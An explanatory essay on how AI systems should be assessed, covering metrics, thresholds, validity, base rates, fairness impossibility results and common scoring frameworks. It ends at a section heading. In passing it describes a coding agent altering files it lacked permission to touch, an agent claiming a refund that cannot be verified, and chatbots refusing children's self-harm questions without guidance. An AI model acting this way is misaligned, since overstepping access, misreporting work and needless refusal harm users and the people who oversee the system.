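# How the characteristics of an AI system determine how it should be assessed

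## What is being assessed, and what are metrics, procedures and resources?

Assessing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering evidence about how it behaves and using that evidence to decide whether to release, buy, restrict or repair the system. Developers do this before a launch, buyers before a purchase, and regulators and independent testers at various points between the two and afterwards.

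AI systems can have little in common beyond the name. An airport border gate photographs a traveller, compares the face with the passport photograph, and opens if the faces match. A hospital tool summarises a patient's reports for the doctor. A coding agent takes a programmer's request, such as fixing a bug, and works through many steps without help, reading files, editing them and running tests. A driverless taxi carries passengers through city traffic. These four systems should be assessed differently. Working out how and why requires clearly defined terms, because people in the field use words like "model", "system" and "evaluation" loosely.

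### Models, systems and products

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions are often ambiguous, especially about the boundary between model and system. For today's neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that ties the parts together. In the border gate, the model turns two photographs into a similarity score. The system also includes the camera, the passport reader, the score at which the door opens, and the rule that sends a rejected traveller to an officer.

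A product is a system that someone offers to particular people for particular purposes. Its intended use consists of those people, those purposes and the conditions in which the product is meant to be used. One system can become more than one product. For example, summarising software sold to specialists is a different product to assess from the same software sold to patients.

Courts have also had to distinguish models from the systems built on them. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers, whose added components had drawn out the content, and not with the underlying model.

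A good result for a model therefore does not by itself show that a product built on it will perform well. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue this in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, drawing on their experience as practitioners at Microsoft. A coding agent can make the change that the programmer asked for and also alter files that it had no permission to touch. Medical documentation software can produce fluent text and still save a wrong dosage, or omit a "not", in the patient's record. Conversely, a product's access controls can stop a model's mistake from doing any harm. These cases are illustrative, so they show that a product's results can differ from its model's, but not how often this happens. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) adds some empirical support, finding that a model's output changed with its access to search and with modality, the form in which information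 goes in or out, such as text or speech.

### Metrics, procedures, resources and thresholds

A metric is a defined rule that turns observations of a system into a number or a grade. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separate the metric from the criterion, which is the quality that somebody cares about. They warn that people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the goal.

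For a driverless taxi, the criterion is safe driving. One available metric is the number of disengagements per thousand miles, meaning moments when the automated driving stops and a human driver takes over. A company could improve this number by telling its test drivers to intervene less, without making the roads any safer. More generally, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that safety claims about automated driving increasingly rest on disengagement reports, crash reports and mileage records, and that the way these data were collected may not fit those claims.

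The procedure is the set of steps assessors follow to obtain their observations. For the taxi it might be a simulation, a closed track, a trial on public roads or a review of crash records. Assessors observe different things under different procedures, even when the metric has the same name. In an example from Palia and colleagues, a customer-service agent handles refunds. The agent's message that it has issued a refund is one observation, and the log of its request to the payment software is another. Neither proves that the money moved, so someone has to check the account to confirm it.

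Resources are whatever an assessment procedure uses up or depends on, including data, experts, computing power, access to the system, time and money. Checking what an agent did, as opposed to what it reported, may require resources that a generic grading tool does not supply. Palia and colleagues expect that assessors may need controlled test environments, snapshots of the system's state before and after the agent acts, and a way to establish which actions the agent had permission to take.

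The last term is the threshold, the value of a metric at which a system counts as good enough for a stated use. The same metric can need different thresholds for different uses. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable in a tool that suggests file names but unacceptable in one that copies out dosages. Palia and colleagues hold that no universal passing score exists, partly because different decisions need different evidence. For example, one confirmed case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, regardless of the average rate, whereas choosing between two versions of a product requires matched measurements of both.

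### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

Engineers often shorten testing, evaluation, verification and validation to TEVV. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described how the four relate in its *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard. The standard has moved slowly, and NIST's project page still listed only the outline when it was updated on 30 July 2026. In August, NIST released a separate draft method for building custom assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

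Evaluation, the broadest term, means determining, in numbers or words, whether and how far something meets documented criteria, using a clear, documented method. Testing is a type of evaluation that measures defined characteristics with a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Examples include counting how many questions from a fixed list a system answers correctly, and sending it thousands of requests at once to see how it handles the load. Interviewing doctors about whether they find the hospital tool's summaries useful is evaluation but not testing in this strict sense.

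Verification means checking whether developers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking whether the system meets the requirements of a particular use. Suppose the hospital's contract demands summaries of under 300 words that list every medication in the source reports and appear within ten seconds. A verifier needs only the contract, the tool and some reports. A validator also needs to know that the readers are emergency doctors with two minutes per patient, which omissions would mislead them, and whether they go back to the original reports when something looks odd. The tool could pass verification and fail validation, for instance by listing thirty medications in full when the patient stopped taking most of them years ago.

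The maker of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use, can verify it against a specification. Validation has to wait until somebody chooses a use, and it then often falls to a different organisation. According to NIST, developers understand the model but rarely see how resellers and customers will use it, while customers know their own requirements but lack the technical insight.

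### The properties people want

Criteria for an assessment can come from a contract, a law or a professional standard. A common starting point is NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. Trustworthiness here means the set of properties that would justify relying on a system, and NIST lists seven:

- Valid and reliable: the system meets the needs of its intended use, and goes on doing so under the stated conditions.
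- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attacks, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it arrived at an output and what that output means for their purpose.
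- Privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over facts about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the people responsible look for harmful bias and discrimination, and reduce them.

NIST treats the first property as the base for the rest. The properties seldom all matter equally in one setting, and they can conflict. For example, when data are sparse, a technique that protects privacy can lower accuracy. NIST therefore leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. That is sensible, but most of the work remains, because no instrument can directly measure a chatbot's safety.

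### How a concept becomes a number

Social scientists have faced this difficulty for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow their method in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The method starts with a background concept, which is the broad set of meanings that people attach to a word. Assessors narrow this to an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. From the definition they build instruments, such as annotation guidelines, scoring rules and classifiers, and use them to measure a sample of outputs. They then question the results and often revise the definition.

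People can mean different things when they call a chatbot "safe for children". One parent may be thinking of sexual content, another of bullying, and a regulator of the collection of children's data. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) narrowed the concept to children aged 7 to 11 and to six qualities of a response: safe content, language that suits the age, emotional support, moral guidance, sensible boundaries and fit with the child's culture. Under this definition, a medically accurate answer to "How are babies made?" can still fail if it goes into adult detail. They assess these qualities with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It includes 500 basic prompts, and a model judge (an AI model that grades the outputs of another) scores each response from 1 to 5 on each quality.

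*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim in similar words but measures something different. It adapts 200 adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers, to two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. Human annotators labelled whether each model gave way and graded its response on a scale from 0 to 5 between firm refusal and full compliance. The same reply can therefore be judged differently under the two methods. If a child mentions self-harm and the chatbot simply declines to discuss it, the chatbot has not given way, but Arif and colleagues count the reply as a failure. Their judge found refusal without adequate guidance in 83.8% of responses in the self-harm category. Jiao and colleagues do grade the quality of a refusal, since a vague one may encourage a child to keep asking, but their scale still centres on refusal. Neither team is wrong,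 because they defined different things, but a buyer who sees only "child safety score" on a brochure cannot tell which was measured.

Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what people take it to measure. (NIST's "valid", in the list above, describes a system rather than a measurement.) Wallach and colleagues offer seven ways of probing it. Face validity means that the definition and the instrument look reasonable. Content validity means that the measure covers the important parts of the concept and leaves out what does not belong. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other things. A child-safety score, for example, should not just track politeness. Hypothesis validity means that the results agree with what people already know about the concept. Predictive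 validity means that the results forecast related events outside the test, such as complaints from parents. Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. If a score rewarded refusal, for example, companies might train chatbots to refuse every awkward question, and children would take those questions elsewhere.

Arif and colleagues have evidence on some of these points. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology examined the scenarios and scoring criteria and found them realistic and well grounded, which supports face and content validity. The team also compared candidate judges on 100 responses. The judge they chose agreed moderately to strongly with the six others and gave lower scores on average. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI models may share blind spots. The team also does not assume that the judge is accurate because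 it is strict.

Their most useful result is that scores depended on context. When nothing in the prompt indicated a child, the 13 models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When an instruction told the model that it was answering a child aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. The only change was one line in the system around the model. A low score without that line does not necessarily mean the model is bad, since an adult could have typed the same question and been well served by the answer. A school buying a homework helper that tells the model the pupil's age should look at the higher figures, and a parent whose child uses an ordinary chatbot should look at the lower ones. Wallach and colleagues give the general rule that assessors must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

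### Four basic rates

Some outputs are easier to score because each one is either right or wrong. Suppose the border gate's job is to detect impostors, people travelling on someone else's passport. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of impostors that the gate stops. Specificity is the share of honest travellers that it lets through. Precision is the share of stopped travellers who are impostors. The base rate is the share of all travellers using the gate who are impostors.

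People often mistake sensitivity for precision, and the base rate can drive the two very far apart. Imagine a gate with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99% each, and a million travellers of whom 100 are impostors. The gate stops 99 of the impostors. It also stops 1% of the 999,900 honest travellers, which is 9,999 people. Precision is therefore 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%: about a hundred of every 102 alarms, and in fact slightly more, are false. In general,

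precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

If one traveller in a hundred were an impostor, the same gate would have a precision of 50%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, would not help a buyer, because a gate that opened for everybody would be right 99.99% of the time at the original base rate.

The operators can trade one kind of error for the other. If they require a closer match before the door opens, the gate stops more impostors but also more honest people. The right balance depends on what happens after an error. For example, a short wait for an officer is a much smaller harm than a missed flight.

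All these rates have to be calculated over a known population. A team that searches for failures can prove that an impostor with a good mask gets through, which is useful to know. But Palia and colleagues point out that a search designed to find failures does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Five characteristics that shape an assessment

The examples so far have differed in several ways at once, so it helps to separate five characteristics: the kind of output a system produces, the form of its input data, how its developers built it, how independently it acts, and the setting in which people use it. Other divisions are possible, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators use, published its own in 2022. Typical versions of the four systems compare as follows.

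| System | Output | Data | Way of building | Independent action | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border gate | Match or no match | Face photographs | Model trained for one task | Opens the door; an officer handles rejections | Airport border control |
| Hospital tool | Written summary | Medical reports | General-purpose model with added instructions | None; a doctor reads and decides | Hospital ward |
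| Coding agent | Changes to files | Code and written requests | General-purpose model with tools and software around it | Many steps between human checks | A company's software |
| Driverless taxi | Steering and braking | Camera and other sensor data | Several models combined with conventional software | Continuous, with no driver | Public roads |

The hospital tool and the coding agent could run on the same model. An assessor who knew only that model's benchmark scores would still have to find out whether the hospital tool leaves allergies out of its summaries and whether the coding agent deletes files.

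## Can one set of metrics serve every AI system?

In *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for a workshop, NIST said it did not believe that anyone could develop "a single and meaningful evaluation/metric/measurement-method" for all of AI. Such a measure would help a hospital choose between summarising tools or a regulator compare hundreds of products, but NIST pointed out that AI applications are diverse, each can operate in many settings, and people want to know about several properties of each system. NIST had evaluated thousands of systems since it began with fingerprint matching in the late 1960s, but it explained its belief only briefly, and the draft predates the wide use of general-purpose chatbots.

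Four arguments support NIST's conclusion. A metric may be undefined for a system's output. It may be defined but measure something irrelevant to the product. It may be impossible for a system to satisfy several desirable metrics at once. And a score good enough for one use may be inadequate for another.

### Undefined and irrelevant metrics

Some metrics do not apply to every AI system. Disengagements per thousand miles, for example, is meaningless for a hospital tool. Metrics that sound more general can have the same problem. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure of whether an agent waits for confirmation before it takes a high-impact action. The hospital tool takes no actions, so the measure becomes zero divided by zero. A score of 0 would make the tool look reckless, and 100% would credit it with a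 safeguard it does not have, so the framework marks such cases "not applicable".

Sometimes a metric makes sense for a system but the assessor cannot calculate it. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One standard measure of it is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. Some companies give customers these probabilities, but others return only text. When only text is available, Raza and colleagues also enter "not applicable", unless the assessor asks the model to state its confidence in words, which is a different procedure.

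Irrelevant metrics are harder to spot because they still produce a score. Suppose someone asks the coding agent in a questionnaire whether it would delete a file without permission. Any agent that can read and write can answer, and the share of acceptable answers is easy to calculate. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises using such answers to infer how a system will behave in real deployments. Answering a question about deleting files is a different task from working through a folder with permission to delete.

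### Fairness metrics that cannot all be satisfied

Assessors might avoid the previous problems by choosing metrics more carefully, but the next problem follows from arithmetic and would remain even with unlimited data.

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the US from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that Black and white defendants who were rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were accurate. She also showed that the tool could not satisfy both sides'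 demands at once.

Her argument rests on one equation, which holds for each group separately:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for precision. Here it is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
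- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless rates high-risk.

A tool that predicts reoffending can have the same positive predictive value (0.8) and false negative rate (0.2) in two groups but different false positive rates, if the groups reoffend at different rates. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend and the tool rates 400 of them high-risk. These 400 must make up 80% of all high-risk ratings, so there are 500 such ratings, of which 100 are wrong. The false positive rate is 100 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 20%. In a second group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 20%, the tool rates 160 of the 200 reoffenders high-risk. It gives 200 high-risk ratings in total, of which 40 are wrong, so the false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times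 as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second.

The designers could remove this gap only by making another metric worse. If they raised the second group's false positive rate to 20% and kept its false negative rate the same, its precision would drop from 80% to 50%. If they lowered the first group's false positive rate to 5% and kept its precision the same, the tool would miss 80% of that group's reoffenders.

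In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable once precision was equal. These rates are based on recorded offences, which depend partly on policing. The conflict can be larger between other groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a reanalysis of COMPAS data, compares men and women. To give high-risk and low-risk ratings the same predictive value for both sexes, a court would need a threshold of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rates would then be about 39% for men and 9% for women.

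In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no ratings. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that reoffenders receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not reoffend.

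The conflict takes only a few lines to derive. In a group with base rate p, let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. The tool would then have to give every future reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%.

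The two exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. (With yes-or-no ratings, a tool that never raises a false alarm also avoids Chouldechova's conflict, even if it misses some reoffenders.) Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, and to fields outside the courts, such as medical diagnosis and advertising.

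An assessor can calculate all of these fairness metrics for the same tool and publish them side by side, but cannot sensibly require equality on all of them as a condition of approval, because almost any imperfect tool would fail. The impossibility results therefore rule out a universal set of fairness pass marks. They still allow a common format for reporting the metrics, although someone has to decide which inequality matters more.

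### The same score in different uses

Whether a false positive rate is acceptable depends on what people do with the output. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, a false positive means someone spends extra time in prison for a crime they would not have committed. But Chouldechova points out that US federal courts use another risk score, the PCRA, to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high rating can bring what may be seen as a benefit. A reasonable person could reject a 20% false positive rate in sentencing but accept the same rate for the PCRA.

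Which version of a tool is better also depends on how serious each type of error is. Suppose a high cut-off produces 100 false alarms and 100 missed cases, while a lower one produces 300 false alarms and 50 missed cases. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed case is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed case as 2.6, the errors total 360 at the high cut-off and 430 at the low one, so the high cut-off is better. If each missed case counts as 15, the same errors total 1,600 and 1,050, so the low cut-off is better.

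Like NIST, Singapore's Starter Kit, a government guide to testing applications built on language models, rejects a universal baseline.

### The case for common metrics

If every product had its own metrics, however, buyers would have trouble comparing products. A hospital could not compare three summarising tools if one vendor reported readability, another reported factual errors and the third reported time saved. Regulators would struggle to tell whether products were improving from year to year, and researchers could not easily pool results.

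Letting vendors choose their own metrics also helps them make their products look better than they are. Suppose two systems are equally good, and chance decides which one scores higher on each of ten unrelated metrics. Each system has a 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, probability of leading on at least one metric, so a vendor who picks the metric after seeing the results can nearly always advertise a lead. A fixed list prevents this and also forces vendors to report on subjects they would prefer to leave out.

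Designing a good metric is also expensive because it takes experts, data and several rounds of checking, as it did for the child-safety benchmarks. A large company can afford this, but a firm with five employees usually cannot, so requiring custom assessments for every system could keep small firms out of the market or leave their products untested. Even NIST admitted that it could not address every application and setting individually, "even with great labor". It planned to work on the areas of greatest need and to support shared data sets and standards.

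These are strong arguments for sharing metrics across AI systems as far as possible, but none of them requires a single score for all of AI. How far metrics can be shared depends on whether a proposal covers harm as well as ability, who decides how much each result counts, and whether assessors still need rules about which metrics apply.

### General Scales: rating tasks by the abilities they demand

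*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed proposal for measuring ability. It starts with the tasks and identifies what each one demands of whoever attempts it.

The framework has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 and above, and has a written rubric with three examples at every level. For example, in one puzzle used by psychologists, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

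GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings of five people. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each scale, the team plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more of some other ability. They defined a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

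This definition has the advantage that measured ability does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%, but its measured ability would still be 4.3.

The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also draws considerably on most of the other abilities, so a model could do badly on it because it lacks knowledge. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that a model's score would barely change if its reasoning improved.

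To predict results, the team trained a simple statistical model for each language model. It takes a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the language model will answer correctly. The team scored these predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the language model got right receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks held back from training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks held back from training. Fine-tuning a language model to make the predictions, which needs much more computation, worked equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks.

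Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the study written after its publication in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 version of the study, the AUROC for these two models was 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. AUROC measures ranking, not the share of correct predictions, so these results do not show that the method got 88% of all predictions right.

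This is good evidence that common scales can work for a broad class of systems, although all the questions were text, all the systems were language models, and the tests included few interactive tasks. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so separating today's much stronger models would take harder questions. Once the questions have ratings, fitting the predictor for one model takes about four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned alternative.

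The scales also leave out harm. A system may be able to assign staff to shifts very well and still give the worst shifts to older employees. Zhou and colleagues suggested adding scales for such tendencies, which researchers call propensities, and some of the same people have since done so. Propensities are harder to put on a scale because they can be too weak or too strong, whereas more ability is generally better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both miss the option worth most on average.

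Their formula for the chance of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the strength of the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. If the propensity cannot be too strong for the task, u goes to infinity and the last factor becomes 1, leaving the usual formula for ability. The team tested four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Combining propensities with abilities predicted results better than using either alone.

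In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded the list to 28 by adding scales for traits such as conscientiousness, altruism and the need for power, with 8,376 artificial test questions. The checks are at an early stage. A language model rated each question without seeing the range of propensity its designers had intended. It matched that range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The exercise tested the questions and did not measure any AI system.

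Even a mature version of the scales would measure harm only indirectly. A recklessness score may help explain why a system causes accidents, but it does not count the accidents or the wrong dosages in a patient's record. Romero and colleagues also say that a propensity can be predictive in one situation and completely irrelevant in another. The scales partly account for this, because a rating of 0 for an ability, or an unlimited range for a propensity, marks it as irrelevant to a task. This improves on applying every benchmark to every product, but someone must still collect and rate tasks that resemble the intended use, and the scales do not measure how serious each failure would be.

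### A common list of topics with different metrics

Raza and colleagues, at the Vector Institute in Canada, published their unified framework in September 2026. It is less ambitious about measurement but covers a broader range of subjects. Every assessment has to consider the same eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. The metrics under each dimension vary with the type of system. Assessors examine a language model's outputs, an agent's whole sequence of actions, or, in a system that combines, say, images and text, how well the two agree. A system can need more than one of these approaches.

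Assessors then convert each result to a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"). The conversion depends on the type of metric. For accuracy, higher is better, but assessors compare refusal rates with targets. By default, a model should refuse 85% to 95% of unsafe requests and no more than 5% of safe ones. The output is a profile of eight bands, with no overall score unless a decision requires one.

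This covers harm far better than General Scales does, and it guards against averages that hide serious failures. If 20% or more of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0, regardless of its other safety results. It also has explicit rules for marking undefined metrics "not applicable". Because the list of dimensions is fixed, a vendor cannot quietly skip oversight or fairness.

The common bands are less convincing. By default, any accuracy of 80% or more counts as "excellent", so a hospital tool that copied four out of five dosages correctly would earn the same top band as one that copied 999 out of 1,000 correctly. For rates where lower is better, 19% counts as "adequate" by default, but probably no hospital or bank would tolerate 19% of an agent's actions being unsafe. Raza and colleagues describe the thresholds as defaults and say that future work should calibrate them to particular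 uses. That is the right plan, but it means that a band of 3 need not mean the same thing in two products.

The framework also does not cover every kind of system. It excludes robotics and real-time control, and therefore the driverless taxi. The border gate's face-matching model, trained for one task, does not fit comfortably into any of the three categories. Several of the metrics are not yet operational, and the team has not yet validated the framework in actual deployments. For now, the framework offers a checklist of subjects to consider, with suggestions for measuring them. This provides some of the benefits of common metrics, especially protection against selective reporting, while leaving many of the metrics to be chosen case by case.

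### Combining results into one score

People choosing one product often want a single number. The usual way to produce one is to multiply each result by a weight and add up the weighted results. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, examined how this method affects language models' results on DecodingTrust, a set of tests covering eight characteristics. Three concern robustness, meaning how well a model handles hostile, unfamiliar or misleading input. The other five are toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and fairness.

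An early version of GPT-4 did better on robustness, and a small version of Meta's Llama-2 did better on most of the other characteristics. One buyer might weight all eight characteristics equally, while another whose product will face hostile users might give 20% to each robustness test and 8% to each of the others. Both choices are defensible. Grouping Steinle's figures gives the following:

| | Equal weights | Robustness-led weights | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
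|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robustness tests, average | 37.5% | 60% | 76.5 | 60.7 |
| Five other tests, average | 62.5% | 40% | 64.9 | 83.1 |
| **Total with equal weights** | | | **69.2** | **74.7** |
| **Total with robustness-led weights** | | | **71.9** | **69.7** |

(Steinle's own totals for equal weights are slightly higher, at 72.0 and 77.7, because they use 13% for each characteristic instead of 12.5%.)

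Llama-2 ranks first with equal weights, but GPT-4 ranks first when the combined weight of the robustness tests exceeds about 54%. The models are old, but the arithmetic would work the same way for new ones.

Weighting every test equally still involves a choice, because a characteristic divided into more tests counts for more. Robustness gets 37.5% of the total only because DecodingTrust divides it into three tests. Combining those three into one and weighting the resulting six characteristics equally would increase Llama-2's lead from about 5 points to about 13. The choice of tests also affects the ranking. Steinle found that plain averaging put Llama-2 first on DecodingTrust but GPT-4 first on TrustLLM, another collection of trustworthiness tests.

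One system is rarely better than the others at everything. Of the eight models on DecodingTrust, seven were "Pareto optimal", which means that no other model beat them on every characteristic. Only the eighth could be ruled out without weighting the characteristics.

Steinle's solution is to try many sets of weights. The user states roughly what matters and how confident they are, and a computer draws thousands of sets of weights that fit this description. Each model's score is the share of draws in which it comes first. With a focus on robustness, GPT-4 came first in 81.2% of draws on DecodingTrust. With a focus on privacy, Llama-2 came first in 91.5%. These shares are more informative than a single average because they show whether the winner depends on small differences in preference.

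The method has limits as a measure of trustworthiness. A model that always comes a close second scores 0, and adding a new competitor can change every model's score. The best of several unsafe products could score 100%. Weighted sums also let a good result on privacy make up for a dangerous result on another characteristic, unless the assessor adds minimum requirements like the safety rule in Raza and colleagues' framework. The characteristics in DecodingTrust suit language models, so a buyer of border gates would need different tests before applying any weights.

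Steinle leaves the weights to the user. Raza and colleagues also set no default weights, but they require anyone who combines the dimensions to declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. This stops a vendor from adjusting the formula after seeing the results. It does not ensure that the people affected have a say, since court systems buy risk tools but defendants are harmed by false positives. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. In the COMPAS dispute, a company and a group of journalists each chose a definition of fairness, and the choice determined whether the tool passed.

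## How does the kind of output change the metrics?

The kind of output, whether a decision, a ranked list, a probability or a passage of text, determines what assessors can count, and each way of counting misses some errors. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of COMPAS's errors mattered, but both could count them, because a defendant rated high-risk either reoffended or did not. A hospital tool's summary is harder to score, because nine of its sentences can be accurate while the tenth lists an allergy the patient does not have.

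### Yes-or-no decisions

Decisions have the simplest metrics: sensitivity, specificity and precision. Test reports often combine two of them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The border gate that stopped 99 of 100 impostors among a million travellers had an accuracy of 99%, but its F1 was only 0.02 because nearly all its alarms were false. F1 treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which doesn't suit every use. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues point out in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) that users in high-consequence settings may tolerate more false alarms to avoid missing a single real case, so a system with a lower F1 could suit them better.

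As with the border gate, precision depends on the base rate, which is easiest to see with odds:

odds that an alarm is true = odds before the alarm × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity).

With a sensitivity and specificity of 99% each, an alarm multiplies the odds that a case is real by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. If one case in 100 is real, the odds rise from 1:99 to 99:99, so half the alarms are true. If one case in 10,000 is real, the odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:101. A million cases would produce the following results.

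| Share of cases that are real | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The top row matters because developers often test on equal numbers of real and false cases, which is an efficient way to measure sensitivity and specificity. A vendor can then truthfully advertise 99% precision for a system whose alarms will nearly all be false in use. To raise precision to 50% when one case in 10,000 is real, the developers would have to increase specificity from 99% to about 99.99%. The operator could instead send every alarm to a second, equally accurate check. If the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, it would multiply the odds that an alarm is real by another factor of 99, which would also bring precision to about 50%.

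A system can also reach a correct decision for a bad reason, such as the order of the options. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, checks for this in its index for models that make decisions. The company moves or rewords the options to see whether the decision stays the same, and negates the question to see whether the decision holds.

None of these rates shows how serious the errors are. Two cancer-screening tools can each miss 1% of tumours, with one missing slow-growing tumours and the other the most aggressive ones. A hospital would need to examine the missed cases to find out which kind each tool misses.

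### One comparison or a million

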